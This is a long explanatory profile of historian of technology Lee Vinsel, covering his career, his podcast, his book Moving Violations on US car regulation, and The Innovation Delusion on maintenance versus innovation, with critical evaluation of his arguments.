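# Lee Vinsel: historian of technology and co-founder of The Maintainers

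## Who is Lee Vinsel, and what has his career been?

Lee Vinsel is an American historian of technology who teaches at Virginia Tech. He wrote *Moving Violations* (2019), a history of car regulation in the United States, and co-wrote *The Innovation Delusion* (2020) with the historian Andrew Russell, with whom he also founded The Maintainers, a research network on maintenance and repair. Readers outside the field mostly know Vinsel for the argument he and Russell have made in magazines and newspapers since 2016, that societies overrate innovation and neglect the work of keeping things running. People who follow debates about AI are more likely to know him for "criti-hype", a word he coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings.

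### What historians of technology and STS scholars do

Historians of technology study where machines and technical systems came from, who used them and what effects they had. Inventors are often only a small part of this history. *More Work for Mother* by Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a classic of the field, follows two hundred years of household equipment in America, from the open hearth to the microwave. Cowan found that supposedly labor-saving devices led women to do more housework.

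Vinsel mostly uses the same kinds of evidence as other historians. While writing his book on cars, he explained that earlier histories of auto regulation had relied mainly on published sources. He instead used archives across the country, most of which nobody had used for this kind of history, and the personal papers of serving and retired federal officials. He also recorded oral history interviews.

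Science and technology studies (STS), the broader academic field, examines how people make, use and govern science and technology. It includes sociologists, anthropologists, philosophers and political scientists as well as historians. Vinsel's colleagues on Virginia Tech's *Faculty and Staff* page include Daniel Breslau, who studies the politics of electricity markets; Sonja Schmid, who has worked on how countries might respond together to a nuclear emergency; and Barbara Allen, who helps residents of polluted industrial regions in France and the United States produce health data they can use to press for regulation.

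In the syllabus for his 2016 course *Introduction to Science and Technology Studies*, Vinsel told students that anthropology, economics, history, psychology and sociology had all made great strides in understanding technology over fifty years, but the bad news was that "they hardly ever talk to each other."

### From philosophy to car regulation

Vinsel earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, then a master's and a doctorate in History and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, according to his Virginia Tech faculty page, *Lee Vinsel*. At Carnegie Mellon he worked with engineers, economists and scientists in the Climate Decision Making Center, a group backed by the National Science Foundation that built decision tools for policy makers. His historical question came out of that work. He wanted to know what climate policy makers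 could learn from the government's past attempts to curb car accidents and air pollution, according to Carnegie Mellon University's alumni profile *Lee Vinsel, Ph.D., 2011* (2017).

Vinsel's 2011 dissertation, *Federal Regulatory Management of the Automobile in the United States, 1966-88*, dealt with federal efforts on crash safety, fuel efficiency and emissions. His adviser was David A. Hounshell, a historian of American industry and manufacturing. Vinsel was calling the dissertation "Breaking Detroit" when Brown (2010) interviewed him about it for a history podcast.

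Vinsel then spent a postdoctoral year at Harvard. He held a joint appointment in the Program on Science, Technology and Society, which is part of the Kennedy School of Government, and the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, according to the program's *Lee Vinsel* page. He had three projects there: the history of auto regulation, the only one that became a book; the history of energy systems and energy statistics; and the ethics of personal communications technology.

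He went from Harvard to Stevens Institute of Technology, an engineering school in Hoboken, New Jersey. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he was an assistant professor there for five years before moving to Virginia Tech in the fall of 2017, so he was at Stevens from roughly 2012 to 2017. During those years he held a 2013 fellowship at the Smithsonian's Lemelson Center, a center at the National Museum of American History that studies invention and innovation. In 2014 and 2015 he also had a grant from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, for research and teaching on standardization.

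His articles from Stevens are closely related to those interests. *Designing to the Test*, in the journal *Technology and Culture*, examines how regulators construct and enforce performance standards, which set a required result but let the maker choose the technology. Another article, from 2016, is about the National Bureau of Standards and the car between the world wars. Vinsel and Russell started The Maintainers in 2015, while Vinsel was at Stevens, and published their essay "Hail the Maintainers" in the online magazine *Aeon* in April 2016.

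Vinsel expected to finish the book, under the working title *Taming the American Idol*, in the summer of 2015. By then it covered the period from 1893 to self-driving cars, while his dissertation had covered only 1966 to 1988. Johns Hopkins University Press published it as *Moving Violations* in July 2019, when he had been at Virginia Tech for nearly two years.

He arrived there as an assistant professor and is now almost certainly an associate professor, the middle rank in the usual American system. The university's own page lists him at that rank, as does New Books Network's *About Lee Vinsel*, a host page with episodes up to November 2026. Long Now Boston's *Lee Vinsel* page lists him as "professor", probably in the loose sense that covers anyone on a faculty.

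### The podcast *Peoples & Things*

Vinsel reused the second title of his 2016 syllabus, "Peoples and Things", for a podcast, which he launched on August 31, 2021 with an email to the Maintainers mailing list. In that email, *Peoples & Things Podcast*, Vinsel (2021) wrote that the show would be about "human life with technology", with maintenance as a big theme but not the only one. He would choose guests who had something new to show about technology, mainly from the social sciences, humanities, journalism and activism. The producer is Joe Forte of the Athenaeum, a unit of Virginia Tech's library that helps people at the university with digital humanities projects.

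Cowan, the first guest, talked about *More Work for Mother*, how families' relationship to housework had changed since it came out, and what it was like to be a professor, a woman and a mother in the 1970s. The show typically covers both a guest's book and the life behind it. Catherine Coleman Flowers, who campaigns for decent sanitation in the rural United States, discussed her book on the subject and her childhood in Lowndes County, Alabama. The title of a 2025 interview with Vinsel in *Technology and Culture*, "Using Podcasts to Humanize Scholars", describes this method well. Most of the conversations last between an hour and an hour and three quarters.

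In December 2025 Vinsel interviewed Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, on *Peoples & Things* about Haigh's forthcoming history of artificial intelligence as a brand. The book examines why people have applied the term to very different and often barely related computing technologies. According to the episode notes, they also discussed what that history implies for "our current Generative AI bubble", a phrase that makes Vinsel's own view clear.

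The guests do tend to share Vinsel's outlook, and many more of them doubt large claims about technology than make them. Early interviews on the show's original page, *Peoples & Things*, include Devon Powers on the business of trend forecasting, whose predictions are often wrong; Gemma Milne on how hype obscures science; and Lilly Irani on innovation as an ideology in India. Other interviews have no obvious connection to that outlook, such as Nicole Archambeau's on plague and confession in fourteenth-century Provence.

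Vinsel promised that *Peoples & Things* (2021) would be a weekly show, but by the thirty-ninth episode, on November 28, 2022, it had averaged about one every twelve days. New Books Network, a large network of podcasts in which authors discuss their books, then took on the series and began re-releasing the early episodes in January 2023. The hundredth episode appeared in June 2025. Apple's listing showed 114 episodes in June 2026, and three more followed by the end of August.

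A newsletter, also called *Peoples & Things*, began in spring 2024. It covers humanistic and social scientific studies of technology, and Vinsel uses it to reflect on the podcast and work towards his books. On November 2, 2026, he introduced what the episode notes call "the new show" with a discussion titled "Our AI Moment". His co-host is Paula Bialski, a digital sociologist at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, and the show has correspondents.

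### Jobs, wages and the "New Economy"

Besides the podcast, Virginia Tech lists one current project, a book called *A Good History of $#%@ Jobs*, about why so many households in the United States can barely make ends meet. The university gives no publisher or publication date, so the book is probably still in progress.

Vinsel did some of the groundwork on the podcast. In 2022 he interviewed Stephanie Hoopes, who directs a research center on households that have jobs but can barely cover their costs. Her program repeatedly finds that about 40% of American households fit that description. He also talked to the historian Louis Hyman about the growth of temporary work after the Second World War, and about how white men had held most of the secure jobs of the mid-twentieth century.

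The most substantial published piece of this research is *Join us in preparing people for tomorrow's jobs* (Vinsel 2025), an article in the journal *Science in Context* about Robert Reich. Reich was secretary of labor under President Bill Clinton and remains a popular writer on the American left. Vinsel asks how Reich came to be so sure where the economy was going. The title comes from a speech in Reich's memoirs that he imagined making to the head of the American labor federation in February 1993 but kept to himself. Reich thought factory jobs were going for good, to cheaper foreign workers or to computers and robots, and that workers needed training for the jobs that would replace those lost.

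Reich had begun the 1980s as the leading American advocate of industrial policy, in which government selects and supports valuable industries. Economists attacked the idea, Democratic presidential candidates dropped it, and by 1991 he had moved on to "human capital", the skills of the workforce. Clinton's campaign adopted this idea. Once in office, Reich designed the Reemployment Act of 1994, a five-year, $13 billion plan to turn unemployment insurance into a system for moving people into new lines of work. He argued that the old insurance was based on the assumption that laid-off workers would return to the same industry when business picked up, which was no longer true.

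Vinsel divides the case for the bill into three parts: survey data on "displaced workers", people who had lost their jobs for good; research on which training programs worked; and a story about "the new economy", in which technology and trade were transforming work and skills were the answer. He calls this story mythic thinking, a term he takes from Reich, who had written in 1987 that the country needed new "myth-based morality tales" to replace old ones that no longer fitted. A myth in this sense is a story, not necessarily false, that uses selected facts to guide what people do about them and that nobody has tested as a whole.

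The story fit the evidence badly. The Congressional Budget Office, whose 1993 report was a key source for Reich's department, had found that permanent layoffs were "fairly common even in a healthy labor market." The department conceded in its own report that displaced workers made up a somewhat smaller share of the workforce than in the early 1980s. Reich promoted the bill with a slide headed "Where the New Jobs Are" that listed technical sales, laboratory technicians and similar work. But in 1995 his own Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the fastest-growing occupations up to 2005 would be two kinds of home health aide, a stressful job with low pay. Vinsel adds that the bureau was right.

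This is the most telling evidence in the article, but the 1995 projections came out after the campaign for the bill was over, so Reich cannot have ignored them in 1994. He could have noticed that home health aides had also been the fastest-growing category from 1983 to 1994, and he was still telling the story about technical skills in a 2000 book. A high growth rate does not necessarily mean a large number of jobs, but Vinsel reports that low-wage work filled much of the rest of the list too.

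The bill failed for reasons other than the myth. Hundreds of organizations and politicians endorsed it, but a White House memo of June 1994 identified the problem as "the lack of intense support", and the Republican victory in that November's elections probably ended its chances. A policy can also be good even if the rationale for it is weak. Vinsel quotes a *Washington Post* editorial from December 1993 that backed the plans while doubting the "elaborate rationale" behind them. He objects to the way the administration justified its claims to knowledge. He argues that a cabinet department with its own statisticians was reasoning much as Reich did in his popular books, by synthesis and gut feeling.

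Vinsel would like to extend this to a whole class of public thinkers whose stories shape policy, but the article's evidence for that is weaker. It studies one case, its archival documents all come from the papers of a Clinton aide, and Reich's own papers are not yet open to researchers. He therefore writes only that the case "may well be broadly representative".

Vinsel is still working on the 1990s. In April 2026 he and Ben Waterhouse, a historian at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, released the trailer for a second podcast, *We Heart 90s History*, which Forte also produces. The guests listed on New Books Network's *About Lee Vinsel and Ben Waterhouse* page include two historians of the Clinton years whose work is cited in the Reich article: Nelson Lichtenstein, whose account Vinsel considers closest to his own, and Lily Geismer, whom he had criticized in a footnote for overlooking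 the administration's more interventionist plans.

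## What did Moving Violations find about regulation and the car?

The main finding of *Moving Violations* is that regulation has often produced new technology. Vinsel argues that two common views overlook how much carmakers developed because a rule required it. Many free-market thinkers hold that regulation slows innovation, so government should keep it to a minimum. Others want government to be active but think it helps most by paying for research.

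According to the publisher's description of *Moving Violations*, car safety, emissions and fuel economy "have all improved massively over time." The evidence that regulation caused the improvement is strong for emissions but much weaker for safety and fuel economy. Vinsel also examines where the hostility to regulation came from and ties it to the "innovation-speak" he criticizes elsewhere, according to New Books Network's summary of an interview about the book.

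### Regulation as a "focusing device"

Vinsel calls regulation a "focusing device". The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg used the phrase in 1969 for events such as strikes and production bottlenecks, which turned inventors toward one of the many problems they could have worked on. In Vinsel's account, a regulation can do the same for a whole community of experts: engineers at the car companies, their suppliers, academic scientists and government staff. A limit with a deadline gives them all the same problem to solve. It also gives companies a reason to pay for the work and a test of whether a solution is good enough.

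Research funding can produce ideas, but it gives a company little reason to build them into a car if customers will not pay extra. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that in 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, expected individual buyers not to spend more on cleaner cars and concluded that government had to shape the market. Myers presented himself as a spokesman for industry but spoke in favor of that year's Clean Air Act. Johnson adds that manufacturers had treated emissions as a problem of capturing harmful exhaust gases, but began to rethink combustion itself under the new standards.

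### Standards for cars, roads and drivers

The first part of the book covers the decades before the federal government had any general power to regulate car design. Vinsel had written about this period in an article on the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. The bureau belonged to the Department of Commerce, which Herbert Hoover ran for most of the 1920s. The historian Ellis Hawley had influentially argued that Hoover governed by "association", bringing companies together in conferences and trade associations and letting them regulate themselves.

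In *Virtue via Association*, Vinsel (2016) argues that the bureau went well beyond this. George K. Burgess, who became its head in the early 1920s, wanted it to improve the products on the market, and it took on quasi-regulatory work to make them safer. The sources Vinsel cites include a 1922 specification of laboratory tests for approving electric headlights, road tests comparing fuels, and a 1933 paper on photographing traffic to study how drivers behave. In a conference abstract of the same work, Vinsel describes some of the bureau's methods as "slyly coercive" and notes that its staff called them "clever".

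Another conference paper, *The Business of Standards and the Limits of Government*, describes a much weaker bureau. In that account, the private American Engineering Standards Committee took the job of setting industry-wide standards from the federal government. The two accounts are probably compatible, since a laboratory can lose the formal power to set standards and still influence a market through its tests.

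In an abstract for a seminar at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, Vinsel (2016) names Hoover's department and the insurance industry as the two main drivers of the national auto safety network that emerged in the late 1910s and early 1920s. The network brought together experts and elected officials, used standardization on a huge range of problems, and in many ways produced the car-centered system Americans still live with. During the 1930s, Vinsel writes, attention moved away from accidents and the network "stopped producing new ideas". The network's history fits the idea that experts need something to keep them working on a problem, but it also shows that insurers, who pay for accidents, can supply some of the pressure without a law.

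### Crash safety and the 1966 Act

Safety campaigns before the Second World War had mostly tried to change drivers and roads. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a young pilot, and other researchers studied what injures people inside a vehicle once it hits something. The causes they found included steering columns, hard dashboards and doors that flew open. Vinsel's third chapter is about "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects its occupants in a crash.

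By 1965 car crashes were killing 49,000 Americans a year, according to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*. That November Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the cars' design. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the following year. The Act left safety standards to a new agency, which later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency had to propose each rule, hear objections and then defend the rule in court. Vinsel argues that carmakers used this process to weaken the standards.

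The airbag shows how slow the process could be. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could require automatic protection, but sent the rule back because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. The Reagan administration rescinded a later version in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983. Congress required airbags in 1991, but the requirement did not cover all new cars until the 1998 model year.

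Mashaw and Harfst, two lawyers who have studied the agency for decades, put less of the blame on the car companies. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), they agree that the industry resisted fiercely, but argue that American legal culture made forward-looking rules hard to adopt and recalls of defective cars easy. After heavy losses in court, the agency turned to recalls, and by the mid-1980s it had mostly stopped making rules. Their account is compatible with Vinsel's, since companies brought many of the lawsuits, but it suggests that a braver agency or a less hostile industry would not have been enough to keep the agency making rules.

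### Smog and the 1970 limits

Chemists had known since the early 1950s that car exhaust was a main ingredient of Los Angeles smog, but this had led to little change. In the 1970 Clean Air Act Amendments, Congress took a different approach and wrote emissions cuts and deadlines into the law. New cars had to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car then on sale could meet these standards. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, claimed that they could stop car production in the United States.

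Congress allowed one exception, which let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for a year if carmakers could not meet them. To decide, he needed to know what was technically possible, and nobody did. Part of the reason, Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*, was that a 1969 consent decree (a court-approved settlement) "had created an information vacuum" by forbidding carmakers to share research on emission controls. The decree settled Justice Department accusations that they had conspired to hold back those controls.

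Between 1972 and 1975 the EPA carried out technical assessments and held a series of hearings on whether carmakers could meet the emission limits. Carmakers had an interest in testifying that they couldn't, while companies that hoped to sell them equipment had the opposite interest. One of these companies, the British firm Johnson Matthey, demonstrated that its catalysts worked. Vinsel argues that the agency did more than judge between existing claims. By collecting and testing them, its staff established what the technology could do, and suppliers, consumer advocates and carmakers could all use the result.

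The result was the catalytic converter. Exhaust passes over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, where hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide turn into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so the EPA also had to make sure gas stations sold unleaded fuel. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year. A later "three-way" type also removes nitrogen oxides, but works well only within a narrow range of air-to-fuel ratios, so engineers had to add an oxygen sensor and control the fuel supply more exactly.

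The deadlines slipped repeatedly. The EPA refused the first request for a suspension in 1972, but a court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the suspension and set looser interim limits.

| Decision | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits due | Nitrogen oxide limit due |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA suspensions, 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Act of Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
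| EPA suspension, 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Clean Air Act Amendments, 1977 | 1980 and 1981 | 1981, at a looser limit |

The law missed its dates by about five years but still achieved most of the cuts it required. By the beginning of the 1980s, new cars emitted 96% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and 76% less nitrogen oxides than 1970 models, according to Morriss in *The Next Generation of Mobile Source Regulation*. A request for voluntary progress seems unlikely to have done as well.

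Some of the contrast with the 1966 law may, however, come from the different problems the two laws addressed and not from who set the numerical standards. A laboratory can measure tailpipe emissions, while road deaths depend on drivers, roads, alcohol and seat belt use as well as on the car. For emission controls to work, drivers only had to buy the right fuel.

### Why Vinsel favors performance standards

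The 1970 limits were performance standards. Ann Johnson, a historian of technology, stressed in a 2016 paper for Equitable Growth, a research organization, that companies could develop their own device or license someone else's. Honda, for example, showed in the early 1970s that its CVCC engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter. A rule requiring converters would have given Honda no reason to try. Regulators who write a performance standard also do not need to guess which device will work best.

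Performance standards work for safety too. Most early federal safety standards specified equipment, but the one that led to airbags moved toward judging a car by what happened to a crash-test dummy when the car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour.

In "Designing to the Test", Vinsel adds a step after writing and enforcing a standard, which is whether companies "internalize" it by building it into their design procedures and daily routines. This matters because engineers who design to a test may satisfy the test and nothing else, so a performance standard is only as good as the measurement behind it. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn up their emissions controls during it.

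### Fuel economy and deregulation

The last part of the book covers fuel economy and the turn against regulation from the late 1970s. Congress had passed fuel-economy standards in 1975, after the oil embargo. They set a minimum average for the cars each company sold, starting at 18 miles per gallon for 1978 models. Gasoline prices also rose steeply in those years, and Detroit was losing customers to small Japanese imports, so the standards account for only part of the improvement in fuel economy that followed. Estimates conflict on whether such standards speed up new technology once fuel prices are taken into account.

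Later changes in American cars support Vinsel's argument, but not the publisher's word "massively". Knittel (2012), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, found that the fuel economy of new American cars rose by less than 6.5% between 1980 and 2004, while their average horsepower rose by 80% and their weight by 12%. Engineers kept improving engines throughout this period, but without a tighter standard or a higher fuel tax, companies used the gains to increase power and size.

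Deregulation had limits, as Vinsel notes in the title of his tenth chapter, and Congress left the main statutes in place. But the safety agency changed how it used them. Mashaw and Harfst found that when it returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. The 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking looks similar. According to Worse on Purpose's *Cheap to Mandate, Expensive to Own*, the agency put the rule's cost at $354 million a year, or roughly $21 a car, partly because most new cars already had the camera. Such rules can still save lives by reaching the remaining cars, but they don't focus anyone's attention on an unsolved problem.

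The book's story ends with self-driving cars, which raise the same issue. In 2017 the agency was relying on guidance it described as non-binding. By Vinsel's reasoning, guidance should achieve little by itself because it doesn't require companies to meet a target by a set date. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that the existing system can support both safety and innovation as the technology changes.

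### How well the argument holds up

Frohardt-Lane (2021) reviewed the book in the *Business History Review*, and Louis Cain, an economic historian at Northwestern University, called it "a superb history of automobile regulation" in a review for the website EH.Net. JoAnne Yates, in an endorsement for the publisher, took its lesson to be that "well-crafted regulations" can encourage creativity. The catalytic converter refutes the claim that regulation always stifles innovation, but a historical case cannot show how often regulation helps, or what carmakers would have done without it.

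Bayrakal argues in *The Shaping of Environmental Policy* that technology can also influence policy, since lawmakers may be bolder when engineers already have something promising. Catalysts for car exhaust existed in laboratories well before 1970, though no carmaker was in a hurry to sell them.

Economists have since supplied much of the evidence on emissions that a case study cannot. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues found that emissions per mile from new American vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, and that exhaust standards caused most of the fall. They also found that the standards are not a cost-effective way to clean the air, because old vehicles produce most of the pollution and the standards, which apply to new vehicles, do nothing to get old ones scrapped. Even so, they found that tighter standards would do more good than harm.

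No comparable result exists for safety. Death rates have fallen sharply since 1966, but Mashaw and Harfst report that, according to the agency's own research, much of the drop would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology.

Regulators can also demand too much. A National Academies paper concludes that neither supporters nor critics of environmental regulation are always right, and cites California's 1990 zero-emission rule as an example of overreach. The state had to scale the rule back when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price. The 1970 law and the 1990 rule both demanded technology that nobody was selling, so Vinsel's theory needs a way to predict which demands engineers can meet. In his history, the EPA hearings come closest to providing one, but they took place after Congress had set the limits.

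Bronin (2023) raises a different objection in *Rules of the Road*, arguing that American design standards for streets and vehicles favor drivers and their passengers over everyone else, and that industry groups heavily influence those standards. In 2018 more pedestrians and cyclists died on American roads than in any year for three decades. Engineers and regulators in the 1960s had defined crashworthiness in terms of protecting the people inside the car.

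## Why did Vinsel and Russell turn from innovation to maintenance?

Vinsel and Russell thought that public talk about technology gave most of the credit to inventors and very little to the people who keep things working. Their project on maintenance began as a joke about this. Vinsel recalled in *Happy 5th Birthday, Maintainers* (2019) that on October 29, 2014, Russell sent an email proposing a reply to Walter Isaacson's new book *The Innovators*, in which, according to its subtitle, "Hackers, Geniuses, and Geeks" created the digital revolution. The reply would be a book called *The Maintainers*, about "Bureaucrats, Standards Engineers, and Introverts" whose technologies kind of work most of the time.

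The standards engineers were probably there because both men studied them. Russell had just published a history of open standards, and Vinsel was working on car regulation. Other historians had already made the point seriously. In *The Social Aesthetics of Maintenance* (2019), Meyerson, Russell and Vinsel name Cowan's book on housework and David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) as inspirations. Edgerton stressed how much everyday life depends on old technology and its upkeep.

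The email explains why some accounts date the network to 2014. Meyerson and her two co-directors wrote in November 2019 that they had founded it "five years ago". The Sloan Foundation (2020), one of its funders, gives 2015, probably the year the two men began organizing. Places Journal's *Maintenance and Care* gives 2016, the year of the first conference.

Other writers were also becoming critical of innovation at about the same time. Wisnioski writes in *What's Wrong With Innovation?* that the early 2010s brought the first sustained criticism of a culture that had celebrated innovators for decades. Wisnioski, a colleague of Vinsel's at Virginia Tech, includes in this criticism Vinsel's 2015 essay "95 Theses on Innovation", in which Vinsel played the part of a digital-age Martin Luther.

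### "Hail the Maintainers"

Russell and Vinsel made their case in earnest in *Hail the maintainers*, an *Aeon* essay of April 2016. They describe how "innovation" went from a practice people valued to a slogan worn out through overuse. They first argue that technology is different from innovation, which is only a small part of what happens with technology. People spend far more of their lives using, cleaning and repairing things that already exist.

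They also deny that innovation is good in itself. In economics the word refers to the spread of new things and practices, whatever their merits. ArtsJournal's *We're Obsessed With Innovation, But What We Actually Need Is Maintenance* quotes their example of crack cocaine, a highly innovative product of the 1980s that involved plenty of entrepreneurship and revenue. A less extreme example is the extra housework that Cowan found, which they attribute to rising standards of cleanliness.

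The essay's subtitle adds a political claim, that capitalism "excels at innovation but is failing at maintenance". The evidence includes the poor state of American infrastructure and the fact that people who do the upkeep often earn little or, for housework, nothing.

The essay came out as the first Maintainers conference opened at Stevens on April 7. Cowan spoke there, according to Scientific American's *What's So Great about Innovation?*. Morris (2016) reported on both the essay and the conference in *Why We Should Be Less Innovative*, for *Fortune*. The *New York Times* published an opinion piece, "Let's Get Excited About Maintenance!", in 2017.

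### Innovation and innovation-speak

*The Innovation Delusion*, published in September 2020, makes their argument at book length. The argument depends on a distinction between innovation and "innovation-speak". The book describes actual innovation as "tangible, measurable and much less common" (quoted in a 2021 *American Archivist* review), and innovation-speak as a sales pitch about a future that does not yet exist. Vinsel and Russell call innovation-speak dishonest. It sounds optimistic, but they think it works by playing on people's fear of being left behind.

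Some of the vocabulary, such as "disruptive innovation", "creative destruction" and "fail faster", is familiar from business. Vinsel and Russell also include design thinking, a problem-solving method that design firms popularized. In the book's opening chapter, which appears at Barnes & Noble as *The Problem with Innovation*, they list it with laptops and "grit" among the things American schools adopted to be innovative. They complain that, in most cases, advocates cannot show that such efforts delivered what they promised.

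That complaint is fair, but a lack of evidence doesn't establish that design thinking fails. *A Modest Proposal for Building the Future* (Pang, 2020) describes companies that have used it to redesign their working time. Pang, a Silicon Valley futurist, has studied businesses that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay, some of which treated the change as a design problem. Many of the businesses saw revenue and client satisfaction rise. This doesn't isolate the effect of design thinking, but it does show that some companies that used its vocabulary also made a real change.

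### What the book blames on innovation-speak

The book's most serious charge concerns infrastructure. *Critical Review of The Innovation Delusion* (Brandão, 2025, in *Novation*) cites the book's figures that the New York subway needed between $19 billion and $43 billion of repairs over fifteen years, and that in 2014 federal money covered 40% of the cost of new American infrastructure but only 12% of the cost of maintenance. This split gives local officials a reason to build things they will later struggle to maintain. The *American Archivist* reviewer adds that money meant for infrastructure often goes into bigger systems that cost more to maintain.

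Vinsel and Russell describe companies that spent millions on chief innovation officers while their main business declined. They also describe a library where an associate dean kept giving speeches about "digital transformation". The staff grew numb to them, then learned that making a show of innovation was the way to get their boss's attention, while the daily work of running the library went largely unnoticed. The library is a composite of stories that librarians and archivists had told Vinsel and Russell. The example is believable, but it doesn't show how common such libraries are.

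The book describes something like a caste system in working life, with innovators above maintainers. Pang repeats its main numbers. About 70% of engineers look after existing systems, and maintenance takes 60% to 80% of software budgets. By one estimate, two-thirds of American workers maintain infrastructure, places or people, and 65% of these workers earn less than $20 an hour. Because this category is so broad, though, the pay figure may reflect American wages in general as much as the low status of maintenance.

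### A bucket of water in Saint John

The book opens with an accident in Saint John, New Brunswick, in April 1986. Gas had leaked overnight from a corroded storage tank into the city's sewers, and the vapor came up through floor drains in the basements of downtown stores. At 8:00 a.m. a spark from a bookstore furnace ignited it. The explosions badly damaged four buildings but hurt nobody, and the authorities evacuated 20,000 people from thirteen blocks.

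A neighboring office building, just as close to the leak, escaped damage. Its owner was following a maintenance plan from the engineering consultant T. Douglas Overhill, and one scheduled task was to pour a bucket of water down each basement floor drain. Water in a drain's S-shaped bend keeps sewer gas out, but it dries up if nobody uses the drain. Someone had recently refilled the office building's drains, while the owners of the damaged stores had no such maintenance plan.

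The case illustrates preventive maintenance, which people do before anything has gone wrong. The job costs almost nothing, but it is easy to skip because on most days its only benefit is a better-smelling basement. According to The Correspondent, Vinsel and Russell say the "central paradox" of maintenance is that it is absolutely necessary and usually neglected. The evidence for the Saint John story is thin, however, because Vinsel and Russell got the explanation from Overhill's daughter, and one undamaged building could have been lucky.

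In the last part of the book, Vinsel and Russell want organizations to adopt a "maintenance mindset", which they draw largely from the literature on engineering reliability and property management. They argue that maintenance sustains success, that it depends on culture and management, and that it never ends. Pang adds the more concrete proposals of paying maintenance workers more and funding infrastructure for the long run. In a public talk in December 2020, which Brock (2020) describes in *Decoding Innovation*, Vinsel and Russell also suggested treating each new system as a "technological debt", because whoever adopts it takes on the cost of maintaining it. Sometimes the right decision is to stop maintaining something and retire it.

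### Does innovation-speak cause neglect?

On the web page for *The Innovation Delusion*, Vinsel and Russell (2020) make the strong causal claim that our way of thinking about innovation has made us "poorer, less safe, and—ironically—less innovative." The evidence shows a great deal of both innovation-speak and neglect in the same country, and it offers a plausible way for one to contribute to the other inside an organization, but it does not establish the causal claim.

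Saint John fits the claim poorly, because nothing in the story suggests that the store owners forgot their drains out of excitement about innovation. The same chapter also describes Samsung's exploding phone, the blood-testing company Theranos and a new Miami footbridge that collapsed in 2018, killing six people. These famous failures all involved plenty of talk about innovation, but they were new, and nobody had neglected to maintain them.

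The dates don't fit very well either. Brandão cites the book's figure that public investment in infrastructure fell from 3.6% to 2.6% of American GDP between 1960 and 1984. Vinsel and Russell date the start-up mentality to the years since the dot-com crash of 2001, and Vinsel has more recently dated the growth of innovation-speak to the last half century. Much of the decline had probably happened by then. Spending on operation and maintenance also rose from $21.6 billion to $56.5 billion between 1960 and 1984, which makes it hard to argue that the country abandoned upkeep for new projects.

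*Innovative Maintenance, Maintaining Innovation*, a 2017 essay on Libertarianism.org, makes the objection in reply to the *Aeon* piece. Its writer agrees that the worship of innovation is tedious but sees little or no evidence that it distracts voters from maintenance. The writer argues that politicians think in the short term and that planned economies have a poor record of upkeep too. The main example is the New York subway, which the writer says suffers from too little innovation, since newer signals would let trains run closer together. This example is weaker than it looks, because replacing worn-out signals with better ones is part of maintaining a railway, and *The Innovation Delusion* uses the same subway as a case of deferred repairs. But the point about political incentives is convincing, and the split in federal funding supports it.

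Vinsel had considered another cause himself. In *NYT Article*, a message to the network's mailing list, Vinsel (2017) wrote that he and Russell had been thinking about the economist William Lazonick, who warns that share buybacks and the pursuit of "shareholder value" let executives take money out of companies without creating anything. If executives skimp on upkeep for that reason, they would presumably do so whether or not they talked about innovation.

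Innovation-speak probably makes an old problem somewhat worse. People neglect maintenance mainly because its costs are immediate and its benefits are invisible, and a culture that rewards novelty gives them one more reason. To measure that added effect, researchers would have to compare similar cities or companies that value innovation to different degrees. In 2019, Meyerson, Russell and Vinsel called for more systematic work, especially quantitative studies of how people judge maintenance and those who do it. They also suspected that social scientists' interest in maintenance was "at some level, a fad."

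### Are they against innovation?

Reviewers mostly accepted that *The Innovation Delusion* criticizes talk about innovation, not innovation itself. Library Journal's review says so in its first sentence. Pang expected to hate the book but ended up agreeing with it, because innovation depends on maintenance. Robot vehicles need good roads, and future engineers need schools with enough money.

David Shaywitz, who reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal*, was more critical. Shaywitz (2020) agrees in *Tech Impact Requires Deep Engagement With Biopharma Lead Users* that people are biased toward novelty, but he thinks technology has largely been a force for good. He also points out that leading technology companies already compete on reliability. Some aim for "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Vinsel and Russell acknowledge this in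 the book, and it complicates their view that Silicon Valley is the source of the problem.

The more interesting part of Shaywitz's review defends hype. Nobody knows at first what a new technology is for. Thomas Edison, for example, expected people to use the phonograph to record wills. On this view, the hustle around a new technology is a chaotic search for something valuable. That may well be true of some hype, but it does not excuse false promises, and Shaywitz concedes that technology companies had promised extravagant things for drug development and so far done very little. Shaywitz gives most of the credit for progress to "lead users", practical front-line workers who adapt a tool to a problem they know well. They have a lot in common with Vinsel and Russell's maintainers.

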